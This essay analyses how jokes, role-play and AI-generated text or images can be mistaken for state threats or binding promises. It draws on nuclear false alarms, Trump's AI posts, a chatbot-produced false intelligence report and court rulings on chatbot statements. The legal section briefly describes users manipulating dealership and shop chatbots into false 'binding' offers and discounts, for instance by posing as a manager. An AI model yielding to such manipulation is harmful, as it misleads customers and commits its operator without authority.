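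| Reagan's joke, 1984 | The White House, which wouldn't comment | Days | High | President | Soviet protest |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Colleagues in the room | Minutes | High, with North Korea | Shift supervisor | False alert to the public |
| Drone story, 2023 | The Air Force | Days | Low | Colonel | Headlines and a denial |
| Medvedev, 2025 | The Kremlin | Days | High | Former president | Submarine movements announced |

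A second source helped most when people had to consult it. NORAD's staff routinely compared the display with their sensors, but the employee in Hawaii was not required to ask the colleagues beside him, who knew it was a drill. The check also has to finish before someone must act. By Gates's account, a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and NORAD took eight to rule out an attack.

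High rank makes a stray remark more alarming but also easier to check, since people around the world could see whether Reagan had sent bombers. People of low rank can also cause false alarms. The supervisor in Hawaii had no authority to declare an attack, but his call came through the channel that would have carried a real warning. Readers can also mistake an unofficial statement for an official one. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, American analysts studying Chinese military writing in the 2000s sometimes took unreliable news stories for official positions, and such misreadings contributed to a belief that China had secretly changed its nuclear policy.

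Tension explains less about these six cases than it seems to, because nearly all of them happened when relations were tense. Chatham House argues that rivals communicate less in a crisis, and that what they do say becomes more hostile and ambiguous. That is plausible, but testing it would require more cases from calm periods.

In the clearest cases of mistaken action, at NORAD and in Hawaii, people misread their own side's drill or test in a system built for speed. Foreign governments that read about Reagan's joke and the NORAD alarm only protested. The patrol-boat line is closer to the joke, which is reassuring unless the neighbour has software that passes threats to its navy as automatically as Hawaii's phone companies relayed the alert. The line is also harder to disprove than Reagan's joke, which was shown to be false after five minutes, because a threat to sink boats if the strait closes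 can't be tested while the strait stays open.

### Why famous near-misses are a poor sample

People remember these cases because they were dramatic. Shulman wrote after the 1979 alarm that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence", but most of them ended quietly and drew little attention. The March 1980 incidents, for example, are known from a few secret memos. Anyone who counted only the famous cases would greatly overestimate how often a misread drill leads to action.

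Secrecy distorts the sample in the other direction by hiding some serious incidents. The Pentagon told Carter about a false alert in May 1980 that stayed out of the public record for about three decades. The sample is also skewed because no misreading has led to nuclear war, which makes every known case look survivable.

Stories also become more dramatic as people retell them. Torigian (2021) points out in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's article, that Khrushchev probably never banged his shoe on the table at the United Nations. Miles notes that historians know of so few nuclear near-misses that reinterpreting one changes the picture of them all. If he is right about Able Archer, none of the six cases shows a government readying its forces because it mistook a rival's drill for an attack.

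## AI-made text and images in diplomatic and military channels

There is no publicly known, well-documented case of one government mistaking an AI model's own joke or role-play for another government's threat. Several cases since 2025 come close, but each lacks at least one of the four steps in the argument for concern: a model produces output that nobody meant seriously, the context showing this is lost, a reader changes their estimate of the deployer, and the reader acts on that estimate.

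| Case | Who released it | Did AI make it? | What it was | What readers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago image, September 2025 | Donald Trump | Yes | A film parody | Illinois's governor called it a threat |
| GenAI.mil answer, December 2025 | A user of the chatbot | Yes | An answer to a hypothetical | News coverage treated it as a verdict |
| Chinese ship report, spring 2026 | A military analyst | Yes, at the analyst's request | A false finding | US forces prepared to board the ship |
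| Map including Iceland, September 2026 | Donald Trump | Not established | Unexplained | Iceland summoned the US ambassador |
| Greenland image, October 2026 | Donald Trump | Probably | Unexplained | Critics objected online |

### Pictures on a president's account

On 6 September 2025 Trump posted an AI-generated picture of himself as the cavalry officer from the film *Apocalypse Now*, with helicopters and flames in front of the Chicago skyline and the title "Chipocalypse Now". The text changed the officer's line about the smell of napalm to refer to deportations, and added that Chicago was "about to find out why it's called the Department of WAR". Trump had given the Defense Department that name the day before. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, replied that the president was threatening to go to war with an American city and that this was not a joke. A day later Trump told reporters that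 he wasn't going to war but was going to clean up the cities.

Pritzker surely recognised the film, but he objected to what he thought the parody was for. Later events partly supported him, since the picture was a fairly accurate hint about policy. Nobody bombed Chicago, but within two days the government announced a large immigration operation there. In October it tried to deploy the National Guard, but the courts stopped it.

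A year later, without explanation, Trump shared a map on which the American flag covered the United States, Canada, Greenland, Iceland and Central America. Iceland's foreign minister summoned the US ambassador, Billy Long, and her ministry called the post "entirely inappropriate", according to Tastan in *Iceland summons US ambassador over Trump map showing country under American flag*. Tastan doesn't mention AI, and anyone can lay a flag over a map with ordinary software, so this may not be a case of AI output.

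Iceland had several ways to read the map:

- As humour, it was one more provocation for Trump's followers, and it covered so much of the hemisphere that it could hardly be a plan.
- As pressure, it reminded a small country without an army how much it depends on the United States.
- As a hint about policy, it fitted Trump's repeated statements that he wanted control of Greenland.
- It might also have been a mistake, because Trump had mixed up Iceland and Greenland earlier in the year, as his secretary of state eventually acknowledged. But the map covered both islands, so a mix-up doesn't explain it well.

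Iceland's prime minister, Kristrun Frostadottir, told reporters that there was "nothing funny or normal about making fun of the sovereignty of states" (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Iceland Summons U.S. Ambassador Over Trump's Expansionist Map*). The phrase "making fun" suggests that she objected to the map as mockery. Icelanders had already complained about a similar joke made without AI. In January 2026, before he became ambassador, Long joked to members of Congress that Iceland would be the 52nd state and he would be its governor. He apologised after the complaints.

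On 31 October 2026 Trump posted a picture of Greenland as an American air base, with runways and rows of jets covering the whole island above the words "WELCOME TO GREENLAND". The scene doesn't exist and the picture looks AI-generated, although Raw Story's *Outrage as Trump turns Greenland into giant US aircraft carrier* (2026) doesn't report how he got it or any explanation from the White House. The reactions in the article come mostly from Trump's critics on social media, so they are poor evidence of how governments read the picture.

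Those reactions still cover much the same range as the readings of the Iceland map. One commentator joked that Trump was playing Battleship with an entire country. Orla Joelsen, a political activist from Greenland, asked whether this was his "latest fantasy of owning our country". Joelsen also pointed out that the United States plans two new military facilities on the island and improvements to its existing space base. He called this cooperation, not ownership, but it means the picture exaggerated an actual policy.

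Less than six weeks earlier, Trump had signed a deal on Greenland's security with the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland. A Danish official trying to predict what Washington would do should give the deal much more weight than the picture, since Washington would lose more by breaking a signed agreement than by deleting a post. The picture might be better evidence of what Trump would like to do if he could.

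All three posts fit the four-step argument poorly. The first step, whether anyone meant the output seriously, is disputed, and it concerns Trump's intentions, not a model's. He published the Iceland and Greenland images without a frame, so none was lost as they spread. Readers correctly attributed the posts to his account, but that doesn't always show who chose them. In February 2026 the White House blamed a staff member for a racist video posted there. Iceland acted by delivering a protest, which governments often do without expecting an attack.

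### How a joke can put pressure on a counterpart

Suppose the minister in the strait dispute posts an AI picture of the neighbour's patrol boats on the seabed, with cartoon fish swimming through them. The neighbour asks whether this is a threat, and the minister replies that the neighbour has no sense of humour.

On the earlier figures, the neighbour should put its navy on alert if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 5%. Its allies have to decide whether to condemn the minister, and they will probably want to be more than 50% sure that he meant it. If everyone agrees that the chance is 15%, the neighbour pays for an alert while its allies tell it to calm down, and both are being reasonable. The minister has then made his neighbour spend money, and nobody will hold him to a threat.

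A minister can also avoid having to back down by saying he was only joking. The consequences of backing down deter bluffers, but he doesn't face them, so the joke is worthwhile if it has any chance of working.

For the same reason, the joke is weak evidence that the minister would fight. A neighbour reasoning along the lines of Fearon's model might conclude that a minister who meant it would have said so formally, putting his reputation at risk. But that conclusion is too strong if the minister has other reasons to stay vague. He may be undecided, or he may want to see how the neighbour and his own voters react before he commits himself, which a joke lets him do at little risk.

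That helps explain why governments protest about jokes they understand. If Iceland had laughed off the map, Trump might have concluded that Icelanders didn't much mind, and the next picture would have seemed more normal. Summoning an ambassador takes little effort and puts an objection on record, so it is a sensible way for a government to answer a test of its reaction, even if it sees practically no chance of an invasion.

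A post that looks like a threat may also be innocent. Politicians often post for their supporters, and foreign governments happen to see it, as Katagiri and Min suggested of Soviet public statements over Berlin. A president who posts a picture to amuse his followers may not have been thinking about Reykjavik or trying to pressure anyone. But a deliberately deniable threat would look the same from outside, as it did when Medvedev taunted Trump about nuclear weapons in 2025.

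Officials made menacing jokes long before AI, and cartoonists could already draw sunken boats, but AI makes such pictures quick enough to produce on a whim. It also gives officials a second excuse, because they can say that the software made the picture or that they don't know where it came from. Four days before the Chicago post, Trump told reporters that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. He was talking about a video of the White House rather than a threat, but a minister could use the same excuse for the fish.

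### What constant joking does to real warnings

Suppose the minister posts 50 menacing pictures in a year and follows five of them with a real attempt to seize a patrol boat. Each picture then has a 10% chance of being followed by an attempt. This is above the 5% threshold, so the neighbour goes on alert each time. If each alert uses 1 unit of resources, the neighbour uses 50 units over the year, and the alerts prevent the losses.

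With an image generator, the minister's staff post 500 pictures, and he still follows up five. The chance that an attempt follows any one picture drops to 1%. The neighbour would lose 500 by going on alert for every picture, but only 100 by ignoring them all and being surprised five times, at 20 each. It therefore stops responding. Its losses have doubled because of the extra 450 jokes, even though the minister is no more aggressive than before.

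The jokes can also hurt the joker. If he later wants to warn the neighbour about something he would really fight over, the neighbour will treat the warning like the other 500 posts. He may have to move ships to be believed, which is dangerous for the reasons Fearon gave. He also can't keep up the pressure indefinitely, because it works only while the neighbour thinks the chance he will act is above its threshold. To keep it there, he has to post fewer pictures or carry out more of the threats.

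The neighbour could avoid most of this if the minister joked in one place and gave warnings in another, because it could then ignore the pictures and read the diplomatic notes. Trump uses the same account for jokes and real decisions, so a foreign ministry that stopped reading it would miss policy announcements. In August 2025, for example, he used it to announce his order to move two submarines, a few weeks before he posted the Chicago picture.

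There is little direct evidence that governments discount warnings in this way. Russia's calm about the submarines may have had other causes. Iceland's behaviour counts against a simple version of the theory. By September 2026, Trump had already shared several pictures of Greenland under American symbols, yet Iceland's government did not dismiss the new map. Repetition makes a joke less alarming when nothing ever follows, but if the joker is also pressing for the same thing in speeches and negotiations, each new picture can look like part of a campaign.

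### A hypothetical question for a military chatbot

The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025, during a dispute over a real attack. On 2 September, American forces had struck a boat in the Caribbean that they said was carrying drugs, and a second strike killed two survivors. The administration maintained that both strikes were lawful.

Soon after the launch, a user reportedly asked the chatbot to imagine a commander who orders a missile strike on a suspected drug boat and then another on two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The chatbot replied that this would violate Pentagon policy and the law of war, and called the order to kill the survivors "unambiguously illegal". A screenshot appeared on Reddit, and news coverage presented the exchange as the Pentagon's own AI judging the real strike.

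The chatbot's conclusion followed from what the user had asked it to suppose, and the answer wasn't a joke or role-play. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, so the answer was decent evidence of what the Pentagon's written rules require.

The chatbot's answer was much weaker evidence about the events of 2 September. The user supplied the facts, and the dispute over the real strike was partly about facts, such as whether the survivors could still fight or were trying to recover the cargo. A user who described armed men calling for help from other boats might have got a different answer. The chatbot hadn't investigated anything, and no military lawyer had approved what it wrote.

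This case completes more of the four steps than the pictures do. A hypothetical reached the public, and its hypothetical framing weakened as "if a commander did this" became "the strike was illegal". But the user evidently had the real strike in mind, so people who connected his question to it were not misreading him. Readers also seem to have understood the story as a chatbot embarrassing the Pentagon, not as a change in the Pentagon's legal position. No government is known to have acted on the answer.

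In a more serious case, a foreign officer might ask a similar chatbot, or see a screenshot from one, about what American forces would do if his country's navy crossed a certain line. A fluent answer from a military system would look like a leak of the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire. Whether it was a leak would depend on which documents the chatbot could search, and the officer couldn't tell that from the answer.

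### What an official format does to a reader

Armed forces came closest to acting in a case that involved no playful output. In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that a report had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

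From the accounts of CNN's story by Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and by Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the error seems to have travelled like this:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
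3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. The military began to prepare an interception.

Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation, and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source called it "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The sources are anonymous, the Pentagon didn't comment, and CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

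The third step is the one relevant to jokes and rehearsals. Ynet describes the standard report as a document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. They have good reason to do so if the format normally shows that trained people have weighed their sources. But AI can produce a report in that format without anyone doing this work, just as it can write a tailored job application for someone who has barely read the advertisement.

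Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 ships have attracted some suspicion and two of them carry nuclear parts. Careful analysts read the ships' manifests, find both, and wrongly flag one other ship, so two-thirds of the ships they name carry nuclear parts. A chatbot that reads the same manifests also finds both but wrongly flags one in 50 of the other ships, or about 20, so only about one in 11 of the ships it names carries nuclear parts. If both kinds of finding arrive in the same format, a commander who knows only the analysts' record will believe the chatbot's report is 67% likely to be true, when the right figure is about 9%.

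American officers might also have expected to hear such an accusation. On 19 April US forces seized an Iranian-flagged ship in the Gulf of Oman, and Trump said that it held "a gift from China", which Beijing denied, according to AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026). CNN dates the false report only to the spring, so it is unclear whether it came before or after these events. Either way, a report that a Chinese ship was smuggling weapons parts to the region fitted a suspicion that the president was voicing in public, and Jervis's work on misperception suggests that people check reports less when they fit existing suspicions.

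The organisation also did not require anyone to check the AI's output. Schuler cites CNN's finding that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. The Pentagon's principles call for AI systems to be traceable, but the people preparing the operation learned that AI was involved only when they looked into it. Their defence secretary had promised in January to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. A rule requiring a second analyst to sign off on a report is one such barrier, and it would probably have caught the mistake earlier.

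Retelling obscured the origin of the error a second time. Someone who read only the summary line of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) would think the analyst had misidentified the cargo, but CNN's sources said the chatbot had. The difference is slight, and the analyst was responsible for the report either way. Still, one sentence of summary changed who had made the claim, and a rehearsed threat could be misreported as a minister's own words in the same way.

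The ship case does not fit the first step of the four-step argument, because the analyst asked a serious question and wanted a true answer. It fits the last two steps loosely. The fact that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion got lost, and the people who nearly acted were on the deployer's own side. They changed their estimate of China, although China had said nothing.

An official format could still make a rehearsal look genuine, as it did with the false cargo. "We will sink your patrol boats" looks odd in a forwarded email, and a careful reader might ask where it came from. But suppose a colleague of the official in the foreign ministry asks an assistant to tidy up a folder of notes, and it produces a numbered position paper under the ministry's crest, with the threat as paragraph four. The crest and numbering are frame marks that present the text as serious. A neighbouring state that obtained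 the paper would see the kind of document that several officials normally produce after much argument.

The planned boarding would also have sent Beijing a signal. Putting commandos on a Chinese ship is risky, so Beijing would have had every reason to assume that Washington had thought it over and accepted the risk. The Americans could have explained afterwards that a chatbot had misread a cargo manifest, but that explanation would have been easy to give, and Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe it after seeing their ship boarded.

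## When a chatbot's statement binds its owner

A counterpart can believe a statement that doesn't bind the speaker. If the neighbour believes the statement about the patrol boats, it may put its navy on alert, but the ministry is still free to leave the boats alone. A statement binds when a court or another government can hold the speaker to it. Law is one source of commitment in Schelling's sense because it penalises breaking one's word. Law matters mainly for promises, since nobody sues to make a government carry out a threat.

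### What a reasonable listener would understand

To decide whether someone made a contract, American courts mostly ask what a reasonable person in the listener's place would have understood from the speaker's words and behaviour, not what the speaker privately meant. Lawyers call this the objective test, and American law students usually learn it from a case about a supposed joke.

In December 1952, two Virginians, W. O. Lucy and A. H. Zehmer, had been drinking when they argued in Zehmer's restaurant about whether Lucy could pay $50,000 for Zehmer's farm. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. He later said he had only been trying to make Lucy admit that he didn't have the money.

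Virginia's highest court ordered the Zehmers to sell. In its 1954 opinion, which Cogan (2022) reprints in *Contracts*, the court listed the signs Lucy could see that the deal was serious. The two men had discussed terms for about forty minutes, Zehmer had rewritten the paper so that his wife could sign too, and the paper let Lucy check the title to the land. The court doubted that Zehmer was joking, but it ruled that the agreement would have bound him even if he secretly was.

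The Zehmers would not have been bound if Lucy had known they were joking. They testified that when Zehmer asked his wife to sign, he whispered that he wasn't serious, so that Lucy wouldn't hear. By their own account, then, Zehmer told his wife it was a joke but kept this from Lucy, the other party to the deal. The official's instruction to her assistant also never reached the other party, although she wasn't hiding it from anyone.

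PepsiCo successfully used the joke defence in a case about a fighter jet. It had run a television advertisement for a scheme in which customers exchanged points for merchandise. The advertisement showed a teenager with a T-shirt (75 points) and a leather jacket (1,450 points), then showed him landing a Harrier jet (7,000,000 points) at his school. John Leonard found he could buy points for ten cents each, raised about $700,000 and sent in an order form on which he had written "1 Harrier Jet".

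In *Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc* (1999), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York noted that the jet in Pepsico's advertisement was not on the order form, where the item requiring the most points was a bicycle, at 3,300. The court ruled against Leonard on three grounds: the advertisement was not an offer, no reasonable person could have thought that it really offered a jet, and there was no written contract of the kind New York law required. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit listed these grounds when it upheld the decision in *John D.R. Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc* (2000).

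An absurdly low price doesn't by itself settle whether an offer is binding. The judge in Leonard's case discussed a Minnesota shop that had advertised furs for $1 each to the first customers through the door, and a court held the shop to that offer. A shop might well sell furs at a loss to attract customers, but a soft-drink company has no obvious way to supply a warplane.

The objective test suits AI better than theories that depend on what a speaker means. A judge doesn't have to decide whether a language model can intend anything, only what a reasonable customer would take the company to be saying through it. But the test protects only the person the speaker addressed. Suppose the angry minister in the rehearsal had also offered the neighbour a billion dollars for fishing rights, and the neighbour had found the offer in a leaked email. The neighbour couldn't accept it, because the ministry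 had never made the offer to them.

### Error, manipulation and play

The best-known chatbot ruling concerns a factual error. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy, set out on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim.

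Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It also held that customers didn't have to check one page of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

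The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, rather than finding that the chatbot had made a contract. Negligent misrepresentation is carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and is harmed as a result. The company pays only for the harm caused by its false statement, so a customer who received the same promise but never bought a ticket would get nothing. The case is a modest precedent because it was a small claim, an employee argued it for the airline, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms that it said protected it.

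A year after Moffatt's flight, a car dealer's chatbot in Watsonville, California, agreed to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. A user, Chris Bakke, had told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer, and it did both, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The Decoder attributed the chatbot's answer to Bakke's prompting.

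No court ruled on the Tahoe. Bakke would almost certainly have lost under the objective test, both because of the price and because he knew that the words "legally binding" came from him. Lucy would have lost for a similar reason if he had heard the whisper. Another user, Colin Fraser, is a clearer example. He pretended to be a manager at the dealership and got the chatbot to cut the price of a smaller car from $18,633 to $17,300. Any passer-by would have found that offer believable, but Fraser knew that no manager had approved it.

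Cases in which a customer keeps pressing a chatbot for a better deal are harder to judge than cases of deceit. In February 2026 an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to own a small British business wrote that a customer had spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, and had then placed an order worth more than £8,000. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that businesses should generally honour such promises under the doctrine of apparent authority, which makes a firm answerable for an agent it has led customers to trust. The doctrine fits a customer who asks a question and believes the reply, but it fits this case poorly, because a shopper who has spent an hour pushing for a bigger discount has good reason to suspect that the chatbot is exceeding its instructions. Still, haggling is legal, and a human clerk who gave way after an hour might well have bound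 the shop.

A customer who is playing with a chatbot knows that nobody means what is said, but he hasn't tricked the chatbot into saying it. If he asks an airline's chatbot to play a pirate captain, and it offers him the fleet for a barrel of rum, there is no contract, for much the same reason that Leonard lost his claim to the jet.

### Courts and legislatures since 2025

In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided a case in which a chatbot's promise looked much more like a commitment. A man named Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it told him, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan," according to *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000. Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026). It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court. Liang sued there for 9,999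 yuan and lost.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) sets out the court's reasons. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't make a promise of its own. Nothing showed that the company had used the chatbot to announce a decision to pay compensation. Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise, because people generally understand that such systems produce uncertain output, and the company had displayed prominent warnings. The court might have added that a person who says "I'll give you a hundred thousand if I'm wrong" during an argument is usually showing confidence, not making an offer.

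In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held that the answers given by a beauty clinic's chatbot were the clinic's own commercial statements. The chatbot had told a questioner that the two doctors who ran the clinic, known on television as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They weren't, and the clinic's website had not claimed they were. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, published the judgment.

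The clinic argued that people know chatbots make mistakes. The judges replied that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have installed the chatbot if its customers distrusted it. They also rejected the clinic's argument that it could not control the system, because it had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter as soon as someone complained. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

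The two rulings are easier to reconcile than their reasoning suggests. Liang used a general-purpose chatbot, while the clinic's chatbot answered questions about the clinic and offered to book appointments. A reasonable person expects a business to know its own doctors' qualifications. By that standard, a ministry's chatbot resembles the clinic's when it answers questions about visas and Liang's when it answers questions about Roman history. But the Hangzhou promise concerned the company's own money, which is clearly part of its own business, so the courts may disagree on that point.

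The German judges explicitly left open whether a company is also responsible for false statements that a user provokes with slanted questions. The Tahoe case and most roleplay involve such provocation, so their ruling, though the strictest on companies, doesn't settle how courts will treat playful exchanges.

In the United States, no court appeared to have decided a similar case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that the other side was partly to blame, so they could cite a user's manipulation of the system. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the person directing an AI agent is responsible when it enters a password-protected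 website, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). If courts extended that reasoning to purchases, an agent's purchase would bind the person who sent it shopping rather than the firm that built the model.

None of these decisions enforces a contract that an AI agent negotiated, but older law suggests that courts could easily do so. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) describes a case in which a court held an American insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued. Since 1999, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, has allowed two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Those rules, however, came from a time when programs did what their owners had specified, so a program was unlikely to make a joke its owner didn't expect.

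### Apologies on request and a fall in the share price

Companies are also held responsible for AI statements that aren't promises. In May 2026, for example, a Munich court treated the AI summaries above a search engine's results as the operator's own content and held the operator liable for false claims about businesses, according to the headnotes in LG München I (2026). Judges can fairly easily attribute a false claim about a third party to the company, but a statement about the company's own attitude is harder to attribute. xAI's chatbot Grok produced an example of such a statement in early 2026.

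Grok has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it questions in public. Around the New Year it had been generating sexualised images of people, including children, at users' request. One user asked it for a heartfelt apology that explained what had happened. It posted one expressing deep regret, and several news outlets reported that Grok had apologised. But another user had asked for a defiant non-apology, and Grok had posted that too, telling anyone who was upset to log off. Kyle Orland of the technology site Ars Technica compared the two requests to show that neither reply was evidence of remorse or contempt.

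Both statements were performances that the model wrote at a user's request. It is less clear whether the press presented them as xAI's position. Reports generally attributed them to Grok, not the company. Reuters reported that Grok had acknowledged lapses in safeguards, and that xAI had answered its request for comment with the words "Legacy Media Lies". A careful reader of that report could tell that the company hadn't confessed to anything, but someone who read only the headline probably couldn't, especially since Grok had written in another reply that "we" were fixing the problem.

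If every statement a chatbot made bound its operator, xAI would have both apologised and refused to apologise for the same images. That is a strong argument for the exception that the Hamm judges left open, but the exception shouldn't be too wide. The images were real whatever Grok wrote about them, and a company that lets its chatbot apologise gets some of the benefit of an apology without admitting anything. The outlets could have avoided the problem by quoting the user's request next to the reply.

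Investors can also react to a description of AI output without reading the output. On Friday 12 January 2024, the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its own AI to commercial chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in Hong Kong the following Monday, their biggest drop since 2022, reducing the company's market value by about HK$36 billion.

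The newspaper's source was a journal article by researchers at a military university. According to Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024), the researchers had no military AI and had only typed questions into Ernie, as anyone could. They described the forces on each side of an American attack on Libya, then asked what the Americans would do and how Libya should respond. Ernie ended its second answer by noting that the measures were hypothetical. The newspaper first wrote that the laboratory had "forged a physical link" with the chatbots, implying that Baidu was cooperating. It later changed this to say that the laboratory had tested its system on them, but flagged the change only after trading had closed on Monday.

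Pekingnology takes for granted that the report caused the fall. The timing supports this, but one day's share price can't show what investors were thinking. Even if the report did cause the fall, it may not have misled anyone on the point that mattered. Investors who feared American sanctions might have sold on learning, correctly, that military researchers were trying out Baidu's product. The case therefore shows at most that a misdescribed experiment can be expensive. The alleged mistake was about who had connected what to Ernie, and nobody thought its hypothetical output meant that it was planning a war.

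### Who can bind a state with words

States usually bind themselves by treaty, but they can also do so by making a public statement. In 1974 Australia and New Zealand were suing France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. France refused to take part in the case. That year its president and ministers said publicly, including at press conferences, that France would stop these tests once the current series was over. In its Nuclear Tests judgments, the court held that these statements legally bound France, although nobody had given France anything in return or formally accepted them. Since France was now obliged to stop, the court found nothing left to decide.

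The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for such declarations in ten guiding principles in 2006. The declaration must show a will to be bound, and its terms must be clear and specific. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can always bind their states, while other representatives can do so only if they are authorized and only within their own fields. Courts should consider the circumstances and how other states reacted, and should read the declaration narrowly when in doubt. A state can't arbitrarily withdraw a binding declaration.

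The judges in 1974 worked out France's intention from what French leaders had said and where they had said it, so their approach was closer to the objective test than the word "intention" suggests. They couldn't question the president about his private thoughts, and didn't need to. The larger difference is that a state's statements are read narrowly. A state usually gets the benefit of the doubt when it speaks carelessly, whereas a shop may have to sell a fur for a dollar because of careless wording.

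An African border dispute shows how a court treated a remark that may have been a joke. In 1975 the president of Mali told a journalist that his government would accept a mediation commission's decision even if it ran the border through Mali's own capital. Burkina Faso later relied on the remark at the International Court of Justice, and Mali dismissed it as the kind of joke leaders make at press conferences. In 1986 the court ruled that the remark wasn't binding, without deciding whether it was a joke. The judges reasoned that if the two countries had wanted to be bound by the commission, they could have signed an agreement in the normal way.

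### A promise from a ministry's chatbot

Suppose the foreign ministry in the strait dispute runs a chatbot on its official website. A diplomat from the neighbour's embassy asks whether the navy will stay out of the strait during the fishing season, and the chatbot replies, "Yes, our navy will keep its warships out of the strait until 31 August." Nobody at the ministry has decided this, which raises the question of whether the reply binds the ministry. The reply isn't a joke or roleplay, but the same question would arise if the chatbot had been playing along with an earlier user and the embassy couldn't tell.

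The neighbour has a respectable case that the promise is binding, because it is clear and specific and came through an official channel in answer to a diplomat's serious question. In 1919 a Danish envoy asked Norway's foreign minister about Denmark's claim to Greenland, and the minister replied that Norway would make no difficulties. An international court held in 1933 that his spoken answer bound Norway. The neighbour could add that the foreign minister gave the chatbot her authority in advance when she approved it, perhaps at a launch where she said that it "speaks for the ministry".

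The ministry can answer that the minister approved a tool for answering enquiries but did not give it authority to set naval policy. Norway's minister had the power to bind his country and knew what he was saying. Here nobody with that power said anything, so a court could not infer an intention to be bound. The neighbour could also have sent a diplomatic note to confirm such an important promise, as governments that want a commitment normally do. The ministry's case would be stronger if it had warned that its chatbot's answers are not official policy.

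The ministry has the better argument, and a court would very probably find that the reply alone created no obligation. Later conduct could change that. If the neighbour publicly thanks the ministry and sends its own patrol boats home, and the ministry knows this but says nothing until August, a court might treat the ministry's silence as acceptance of the promise, or hold that the ministry could not fairly go back on it. If the foreign minister repeats the chatbot's answer at a press conference, she can bind the state herself, regardless of who wrote the words.

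For everyday promises, Moffatt's case is a better guide than the litigation over France's nuclear tests. If a government's chatbot misstates a visa fee, for example, the applicant has a complaint under that country's own law.

### When words are an unlawful threat

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a stated readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A government may therefore warn that it will defend itself if attacked. "If you close the strait, we will sink your patrol boats" is much harder to justify, because closing a strait may be illegal without being an armed attack. A minister who said this to a neighbouring state and meant it would probably be breaking the law even if his government never used force.

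An official seems to need less rank to make a threat that counts in law than to make a binding promise. In June 2000 Surinamese naval patrol boats approached an oil rig working under a licence from Guyana in waters that both countries claimed. They told the crew by radio to leave within twelve hours or "the consequences will be yours". In 2007 an arbitration tribunal ruled that this was an unlawful threat of force, although one of the Surinamese officers had said he had no instructions to use force and wouldn't have done so. As in Zehmer's case, the speaker's private intention didn't change the ruling.

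The leaked rehearsal line is not a threat in this sense, since the ministry never addressed it to the neighbour. The ministry would be in a weaker position if a chatbot sent the same line to the embassy. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their orders. The chatbot isn't an official, but officials connected it to the embassy's inbox, and the neighbour could argue that sending its messages was their conduct. The chatbot's lack of authority, which defeats the promise, would then be a much weaker excuse for the threat.

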